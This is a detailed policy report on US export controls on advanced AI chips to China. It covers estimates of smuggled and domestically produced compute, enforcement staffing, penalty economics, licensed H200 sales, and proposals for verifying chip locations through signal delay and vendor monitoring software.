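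The remaining 480,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's total arrived in 2025. Smugglers moved more chips that year, about 280,000, and roughly half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. One Blackwell chip, the B200, has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. Demand also rose after the US government restricted the H20 in April. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China in the following three months.

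### Where China's computing power comes from

Smuggling is one of four sources of computing power that ChinaTalk added up in spring 2026. The publication estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI, April 2026, to the end of 2025 |
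| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | ChinaTalk, spring 2026 |
| Lawfully imported | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk, spring 2026 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk, spring 2026 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk, spring 2026 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 (forecast) | 880,000 | Not given | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

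Using Epoch AI's smuggling figure instead of ChinaTalk's, and leaving out the 2026 forecast, gives a total of about 3 million. Epoch AI says smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, but that excludes chips rented abroad. Including them lowers the share to a little over a fifth.

The lawful imports are mostly chips that Nvidia designed to fit under the limits. By ChinaTalk's count, the A800, H800 and H20 supplied about 378,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents. These chips delivered nearly as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates smugglers did. The 378,000 figure also understates the H20, which is arguably better than an H100 at running models.

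The label "Made by Chinese companies" overstates how much those companies made themselves. Huawei's Ascend chips account for more than three quarters of that row, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of the controls. That would be enough for every Ascend in ChinaTalk's count, at one die for a 910B and two for a 910C, although the Chinese foundry SMIC also made some of the dies. Much of the domestic supply therefore depended on evading the controls, as the smuggled chips did.

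Estimates of how much computing power China rents are the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with bounds of 670,000 and about 9 million. The range is so wide that, in effect, nobody outside the cloud companies knows the amount. A companion estimate by ChinaTalk, based on the work that Chinese models have to do, also arrived at 2.8 million, but its author concedes that the match may be luck.

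American holdings are far larger than China's. Epoch AI estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the previous two years. OpenAI alone had nearly as much computing power as all the chips physically in China, which dozens of Chinese developers share. *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses a separate count from customs records, finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

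That gap serves a policy of denial, but the smuggled chips alone would still be enough for six clusters, each the size of the largest in Barnett's range for a frontier training run.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. China has trouble making both. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing each layer several times with older equipment, which is slow and causes defects. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC on a comparable process. SMIC's best process in mass production also fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to.

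Even so, SMIC may no longer be the main obstacle. Patel and colleagues put its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which dies are cut) a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. They calculated that a single-digit percentage of this could supply more than a million Ascend dies. Memory was scarcer. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million foreign memory stacks, 7 million of which Samsung delivered in the month between the December 2024 announcement of the memory controls and their enforcement. Patel and colleagues predicted that once the stockpile was gone, Huawei would make perhaps 300,000 chips in 2026, fewer than in 2025.

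That prediction looks wrong. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in the year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half of them are 950PRs, which avoid the shortage by using slower, more plentiful memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage at which an AI model reads its input, where arithmetic matters more than memory speed. Another 430,000 chips use up stockpiled or smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 contain high-bandwidth memory made in China.

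Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei makes 1% to 2% as much computing power as the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

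Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how many chips Huawei would produce. In June 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the controls, treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, and Epoch AI now thinks production reached that number. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because even his aggressive scenario gave Huawei only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. Huawei's output rose quickly, but Nvidia was also making more chips, and faster ones.

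Chinese companies can partly make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Huawei links 384 Ascends into one system and plans systems of 8,192, which Epoch AI considers its most competitive work. But China's large sites are still modest by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1.25 for a cluster of actual H100s.

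### Are Chinese developers short of chips?

Critics who say the controls have failed can point to several hundred thousand smuggled chips and to the quality of Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They argue that Chinese developers would be struggling if the controls mattered. There is some direct evidence on whether these developers are short of computing power.

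Black-market prices point to a shortage. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At such markups, a developer with a fixed budget gets between half and two thirds as many chips. Nvidia also refuses to service smuggled chips. But C4ADS found public institutions paying ordinary prices, and CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report of September 2024 that renting Nvidia chips cost less in China than in the United States. Perhaps small lots were easy to find and only large clusters were scarce, but the published prices aren't enough to tell.

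Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to it its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. American developers also want more chips than they can get, so these complaints alone are weak evidence that the controls bind. DeepSeek's attempt to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips is stronger evidence. The company could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It would have had little commercial reason to try Ascend if it had all the Nvidia chips it wanted, although Beijing was also urging companies to buy Chinese chips.

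The trouble was partly software. Nvidia has refined its programming tools for more than fifteen years, while developers describe Huawei's as unstable and badly documented. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview in April 2026, may mark a change, since Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips did some of its training. But Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers both the enormous initial run and the refinement afterwards, which takes much less computing power, and Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips.

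Some prominent people say the shortage is over or nearly so. Nvidia's Jensen Huang claimed in 2025 that China was "very, very close" behind. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports Huawei's claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Both had a commercial interest in these claims, since Huang was lobbying for permission to sell to China and Huawei was selling a substitute.

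When the United States allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, China restricted the imports. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. The restrictions would also make sense if China were willing to accept a few years of scarcity to guarantee Huawei a market. Either way, some of the shortage since then has been China's choice, so American controls don't account for all of it.

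McGuire notes that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and attributes this mainly to China's lack of chips, but lower revenue may also contribute. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, so they would probably buy fewer chips even if Nvidia could sell to them freely.

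### Did the controls help China's chip industry?

The controls have moved customers to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before they began, and Huang put its share at 50% in May 2025. TrendForce's *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* (2025) projected that imported chips would fall from 63% of China's AI server market in 2024 to around 42% in 2025. *China's AI chip swarm hits mass scale*, by Liang and Li in the trade publication DIGITIMES, attributes the rapid growth of more than a dozen Chinese brands to American policy. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

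Market share is weak evidence of technical progress, because a ban on imports raises the domestic share even if domestic chips get no better. Two other observations are stronger evidence. Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024, which made it the fourth-largest customer in the world. Epoch AI also describes how forced adoption can improve Huawei's product. Developers who can't use American chips must use Huawei's Ascends and find the faults in its software, which Huawei then fixes, making the chips easier for the next developer to use. Epoch AI thinks this process is only beginning.

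On the other side, Chinese factories cannot get the best lithography machines, and for a time they could not get enough memory. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited memory Huawei could have made over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. They forecast only 300,000 with limited memory, which was far too low, so the difference is exaggerated. But 5 million would still be more than three times the output Epoch AI now expects. Beijing's 2017 AI plan also listed hardware as a weakness to overcome, five years before the chip controls.

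Much of the dispute comes from treating the controls as one policy. Restrictions on finished chips gave Huawei customers and a reason to invest, while restrictions on lithography machines and memory limited what it could deliver. A critic can therefore support selling China more Nvidia chips, to take customers away from Huawei, and still support the ban on lithography machines. That plan works only if Chinese buyers are free to choose Nvidia, and Beijing's treatment of the H20 suggests that they may not be.

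### What free sales would have meant

A good Chinese model could appear whether or not the controls work. Kimi K3 might show that computing power matters less than US policymakers assumed. Or it might be what Moonshot could build with scarce chips, and a better model might have appeared sooner without the controls. K3's benchmark scores can't settle which explanation is right, because they don't measure what Moonshot would have done with free access to American chips.

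Chinese firms can also build good models without evading the controls, so a good model is not proof that restricted chips got through. Developers everywhere need less computation each year to reach a given level of performance. Some Chinese firms also bought chips before the first restrictions. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. DeepSeek then trained V3 on lawfully sold H800s, so its success reflects the badly drawn limits of 2022 more than the stricter ones that followed.

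By a crude calculation, the controls have kept 1.3 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips out of China. Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue there before the controls took effect, according to McGuire, and its chips make up at least 12 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Had China kept its share, it would have bought 2.4 to 3 million of those. It received about 1.1 million, counting lawful imports and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. Chinese companies also rent about a million abroad, which makes up for a good part of the loss. The true effect may be even smaller, because Chinese firms might not have kept pace with the American spending boom.

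By the same reasoning, the controls may have held Chinese developers back fairly little up to 2025 and may still hold them back a great deal from 2026 on, provided that they cannot rent the computing power they cannot buy. New computing capacity worldwide now grows about two and a half times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and Nvidia's output in 2026 alone exceeds the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. A fifth of that output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times what Huawei can make. Even the smaller case McGuire considers, in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026, would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of China's entire current supply, and China's own factories could not match it before 2028 or 2029.

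Changes in chip supply are a better test than model quality of whether the controls still bind. If Nvidia delivers licensed H200s in large numbers and the developers who receive them soon train much larger models, a lack of chips was holding them back. If their training runs stay the same size, the limit was probably money, software or something else that export controls do not restrict.

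## Inspectors, penalties and changes of policy

### Staff and money

The Bureau of Industry and Security polices many exports besides chips, including firearms shipped to Mexico and aircraft parts shipped to Venezuela. According to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*, David Peters, who runs the Bureau's export enforcement, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the Bureau had collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal 2025 and had funding of about $191 million. In his written testimony, however, Peters (2026) put export enforcement's funding at $87 million. The $191 million is probably the budget of the whole Bureau, including the staff who decide on licences. At the same hearing, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove complained that only 11 export control officers were doing inspections abroad.

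The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, which counts by calendar year, shows penalties rising from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. A few large cases account for much of the increase. Cadence Design Systems, which sells tools for designing chips, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay another $252 million. Both companies had supplied organisations on the Entity List, but neither case involved AI chips, so these sums are weak evidence about a chip smuggler's risk of arrest.

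The Bureau may soon have much more money. A spending bill would give it $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The Bureau has also asked for 290 more enforcement agents. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), a conservative site's account of reporting by *The Atlantic*, says the Bureau now has fewer than 200, about a dozen of them overseas. It also says that three or four agents at a time were guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead of investigating. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments, citing threats against him, and nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a smuggling case.

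The Bureau can replace lost money more easily than experienced staff. It has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, while its head, Jeffrey Kessler, insists on examining nearly every application himself. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) quotes an industry representative who says some applications have waited more than a year. The Bureau reports an average of 62 days for 2025. Both can be true because the average covers about 30,500 applications for all kinds of goods, while the complaints come from companies selling to China in 2026.

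### What an end-use check can establish

The Bureau's main way of finding out what happened to an exported item is the end-use check, a visit to the foreign buyer. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An analyst in the United States searches export records and intelligence for a suspicious shipment or buyer.
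2. The analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit.
3. The officer goes to the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The analyst records the result, and a supervisor approves a rating of favourable, unfavourable (signs of a violation) or unverified (the officer could not complete the check).
5. After a bad rating, the analyst puts the company on an internal watch list and either opens an investigative lead or nominates it for the public Unverified List.

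In fiscal 2025 the Bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, covering every kind of controlled product. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. If there were 11 of these officers, each averaged nearly three checks a week.

A visit shows only what was in the building that day, and the buyer often knows the date in advance. A buyer who has already sold the servers can fill the racks with replicas, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case, or borrow real machines for the day. A buyer who still has the servers can show them to the officer and ship them to China the following week.

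Testing a random sample of machines would usually expose the use of replicas. If a tenth of the machines are replicas, switching on 20 chosen at random has a 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%, chance of revealing at least one. If half are replicas, testing five gives a 97% chance. Sampling can't detect the removal of genuine servers after an inspection. That requires repeated unannounced visits or some signal from the chips themselves.

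Repeated visits help only if someone keeps the results, and the Inspector General found the records incomplete. The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, but chips go through the same process. Analysts searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One searched back 12 months, another five years. Of the 157 checks the auditors examined, 111 lacked supporting records in the central system, and for seven, staff could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report. One company went onto the watch list 706 days after its check closed.

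The auditors also criticised the Bureau for checking less than 1% of exported items. The Bureau replied, fairly, that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction. It added that almost 20% of the Russia-related checks ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating, which suggests that the analysts picked suspicious buyers. But that percentage doesn't show how many of the 544 favourable ratings went to buyers who had fooled the officer.

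### When smuggling pays

A smuggler who is caught suffers the loss *F* and does not receive the gain *G*. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the expected profit is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*, so smuggling is profitable on average when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *F*).

The maximum civil fine is currently $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. If a smuggler's margin is 30% of the shipment's value, smuggling breaks even when the probability of being fined is 0.3/(0.3 + 2), or about 13%. Peters suggested at the hearing that fines might start at four times the value, which would lower that probability to 0.3/4.3, or about 7%. The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, a bill to amend the export control law, would set the maximum at four times the value or $1.2 million. Such legislation was still pending in September 2026, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets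 Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

Whether a fine deters smuggling depends as much on the smuggler's profit as on the size of the fine. Epoch AI reported smuggled chips selling for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would mean a profit of 50% to 100% on the purchase price before the smuggler pays for freight and middlemen.

| Smuggler's margin | Break-even chance of being caught, fine of twice the value | Break-even chance, fine of four times the value |
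|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13% | 7% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 33% | 20% |

Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of all chip smuggling becomes public. If a quarter of shipments led to the full fine, a smuggler with a 30% margin would lose more than a quarter of a shipment's value on average, even under the present law. That looks like enough to deter smuggling, yet people kept doing it. Some of them may have misjudged the odds, but I suspect the bigger error is in *F*, because few smugglers can expect to pay the full fine of twice the shipment's value.

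A front company with assets worth a fifth of its shipment can lose only that fifth. Its break-even probability is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and doubling the maximum penalty doesn't change it. A defendant who stays abroad, like the fugitive in the Super Micro case, may pay nothing. Companies that can pay usually settle for less than the maximum, so Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* describes the Applied Materials penalty, which was exactly twice the value of the transactions, as uncommon. A large firm may also treat a fine as a business cost. A denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports, would be much harder to absorb, but the Bureau suspended the one it imposed on Applied Materials.

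Seizure and prison are better suited to front companies. If agents seize a shipment, somebody loses its full value even if the front company has little money, and this alone lowers the break-even probability to 0.3/1.3, or 23%. Prison threatens the people who set the company up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, its public guide to the law, gives a maximum of 20 years per violation. There is no obvious way to include a prison term in the formula, and the threat won't deter someone the United States can't arrest.

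Higher fines could also reduce *p*. Companies sometimes report their own violations, and Peters warned against discouraging them from doing so. If quadrupling fines deterred enough companies from reporting to halve the chance of detection, the increase would achieve nothing.

### Selling the H20 and the H200

Some restricted chips reached China because the US government decided to allow them. In April 2025 it required licences for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that officials justified the requirement to Nvidia by citing a risk that the H20 would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and said it would last "for the indefinite future". About three months later the administration let sales resume. The Bureau lists the April restriction among its achievements of 2025.

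On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then began deciding such licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The government's share took the form of a 25% tariff. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may have been a way round the legal ban on charging for export licences.

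In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing data. Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to send 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Bureau approved 879,868, or about a quarter. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together these four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and the Pentagon has designated all of them as Chinese military companies.

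An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, and an MI325X is faster. If all the approved chips had been delivered, they would have supplied at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. But few of them seem to have arrived. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that several of the largest orders were marked "not shipped". When an earlier committee chairman revealed that $23 billion worth of exports to blacklisted Chinese companies had been approved in early 2022, the Bureau also pointed out that licences can go unused, as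 Reuters' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023) reported.

Nvidia and its allies in the administration argue that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will buy Huawei's, giving Huawei money to improve them. They add that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best product and that the licences set strict conditions and limit volumes. A defender of the January rule, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), said that it excludes military users and restricts remote access to the chips.

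Critics of the sales come from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, called the policy a strategic mistake and noted that the Justice Department had broken up a network smuggling H200s a month earlier. Mast sponsored a bill to limit chip sales to China. In Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), he tells the White House adviser David Sacks that Sacks is free to recommend H200 sales to Trump, but that Mast advises against them. According to the Congressional Research Service, former officials also object that the government is trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions.

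The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies would still choose Nvidia over Huawei in large numbers, as supporters of the sales claim. But they also suggest that Huawei was far from meeting demand, so the sales would have added to China's computing power as well as displacing Huawei's chips. Some buyers may have asked for more than they wanted because they expected their requests to be cut.

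The effectiveness of the licence conditions depends on how well they are checked. Verifying 880,000 chips would mean inspecting about 110,000 eight-chip servers in China. Lawmakers asked Peters whether requests for checks there faced long delays. He said he had not yet seen evidence of such delays, but agreed that a year's wait would be unreasonable.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List names particular companies, and its restrictions traditionally didn't reach a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company unless the Bureau listed it too. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, meant to change this, extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50% or more, directly or through other companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the listed parties' stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one and 20% by another is covered.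 Control alone doesn't count, so a company would stay outside the rule if a listed company held 49% of it and appointed its whole board, although an exporter who knows of the stake should look more closely.

The rule lasted about six weeks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, the United States suspended it for a year, and China in return suspended restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that the Bureau extended it by two months, in line with a longer trade truce. Unless the two governments extend the truce again, the rule will return on 10 January 2027.

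The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips, because the chip rules already cover companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. It matters more for goods that those rules don't cover, and for listed companies based elsewhere. It also creates more paperwork for the Bureau. Reuters notes that when the Bureau put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, it had to add the company's Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries too.

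### Evaded rules and relaxed rules

An H200 chip in a Chinese data centre may have been smuggled or exported under a licence. More inspectors and larger fines might have stopped a smuggled chip, but they don't affect licensed exports, which a government can reduce by refusing applications. Anyone who counts both kinds of chip as failures of enforcement will underestimate what enforcement could achieve.

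Relaxing a rule can still make the remaining rules harder to enforce. When no H200 could lawfully be in China, finding one there proved a violation. Once some are licensed, an investigator has to trace serial numbers to tell whether a chip was smuggled. A lawful supply could also reduce smuggling by lowering black-market prices, but so few chips were delivered that the effect was probably small. Frequent reversals can also slow the Bureau's work. Kate Koren, a former Bureau official now at CSIS, told NPR that the agency's leaders were unsure of the direction of policy and that this was delaying licence decisions.

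The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 and visited it with local authorities in June 2025, according to MeriTalk. Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month, but the government did not put it on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Investigators sometimes have good reason to wait while they gather evidence, and the Justice Department had taken over the criminal case. Still, several other departments had supported the listing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce "has the pen". In the 17 months between Nvidia's halt and the listing, other suppliers could lawfully have sold Megaspeed advanced chips for use in Singapore without a licence, unless the company was in fact Chinese-owned.

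## Checking where chips are and what they are doing

Signals from the chips could show their locations every day, and engineers have already tried a crude version of this on Nvidia's H100. Learning what a chip is calculating is much harder, and most methods are still only proposals.

### Distance from delay

An advanced AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key, a long number that differs from chip to chip. The chip can use it to sign a message, which means attaching a code that nobody without the key could produce. Location checks work like this:

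1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

The number is new each time, so a recording of an old reply is useless. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for every millisecond the round trip takes.

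This gives only a chip's maximum distance from the landmark. The Chinese border is a little over 800 km from Bangkok, so a landmark in Bangkok that gets a reply within 8 ms can rule out China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the border, so a landmark there would have to get a reply in under 1.5 ms to do the same. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but nobody can make the signal travel faster than light. The rule therefore has to require proof that a chip is near an approved landmark, and treat a slow reply as a failure.

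Real networks blur the measurement. The reply passes through the server's operating system, its network card and a series of routers, and the cables rarely run straight. The verifier has to accept the slowest reply that an honest chip is likely to give, and Rajaraman and colleagues show how this helps a cheat:

*hidden distance* = 100 km × (*T* − *T*<sub>min</sub>)

Here *T* is the longest delay that the verifier accepts and *T*<sub>min</sub> is the fastest honest reply, both in milliseconds. If honest replies take between 2 and 10 ms, a smuggler with a fast private cable can relay the messages from a chip 800 km away and still pass. Repeating the test and using landmarks near the data centres both help. Repetition works because network problems only add time, so the fastest of a hundred replies is close to what distance alone requires. Even so, Georgetown University's Center for Security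 and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to confirm which country a chip is in if it is in Bangkok, and probably if it is in Hanoi, but not if it is next to a border.

The test locates the chip's key, so anyone who extracted the key could put it in a computer near the landmark and run the chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security issue. Each chip has its own key, so a thief would have to attack chips one at a time. Ansari thinks attacking thousands of chips this way would be uneconomic even for a government. He worries more about someone compromising the chip's design or the factory, which could affect a whole production run.

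Chips in boxes can't reply to a location test, so the test reveals nothing between the factory and the data centre. A smuggled chip can also go undetected by not replying if nobody expects a reply. The test becomes useful when an agency keeps a list of chips that should be replying from Thailand and investigates those that don't. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have produced signed replies. If the buyer had been required to connect each machine within a month of delivery, the missing replies would have exposed the scheme long before an auditor reached the warehouse.

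The cost is small. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Ansari estimates less than $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance. Both estimates rely on the same earlier study, so the gap between them is puzzling, but even $12.5 million would buy only about 360 H100s.

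### Nvidia's software

In December 2025 Nvidia presented software that lets a data centre's operator monitor its chips, including their physical location. The software was optional, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. The operator installs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia, this program collects readings such as power consumption, temperature and errors for display in an online portal. Fleet Intelligence runs on chips from the H100's generation onwards, but only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips can use it to confirm their identity cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

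*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia did not disclose a starting date, any penalties for customers who fail to comply, or how it would establish a chip's location during a government audit.

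Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were Blackwells, they would make up only about 2% of the Nvidia computing power that existed at the end of 2025. A bigger weakness is that the program runs on the customer's own server, and Rajaraman and colleagues observe that the customer can disable or remove it. An honest company can therefore use it to show that its chips are in place, but it constrains a dishonest one only if Nvidia treats missing reports as a reason to stop selling to that customer.

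### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something like this. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, days after the Super Micro indictment. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require that every covered chip sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion. Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs that their products had been diverted.

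Descriptions of the bill differ on how much it demands. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a press release from the House committee on China, says that it mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says that it does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch, and that the Commerce Department could waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness. The bill's text fits the second reading better. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the options include "periodic on-site audits" as well as signal-based checks. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced. If the department accepts such audits as enough, the law will mainly add more of the announced visits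 that smugglers have already prepared for.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The two positions are partly compatible, because Nvidia offers software that locates a cooperative customer's chips, but nobody has yet shown at scale a check that works against a customer who is trying to evade it.

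By early December 2026, the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, that Senator Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed.

### Checks that need no new electronics

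Avellar and Grunewald compare ten checks that the government or companies could introduce within about a year. Six of them concern location:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Cost and labour; staged displays |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Synthetic video |
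| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Synthetic video |
| Demanding the return of randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | Relayed signals; no view of chips in transit |

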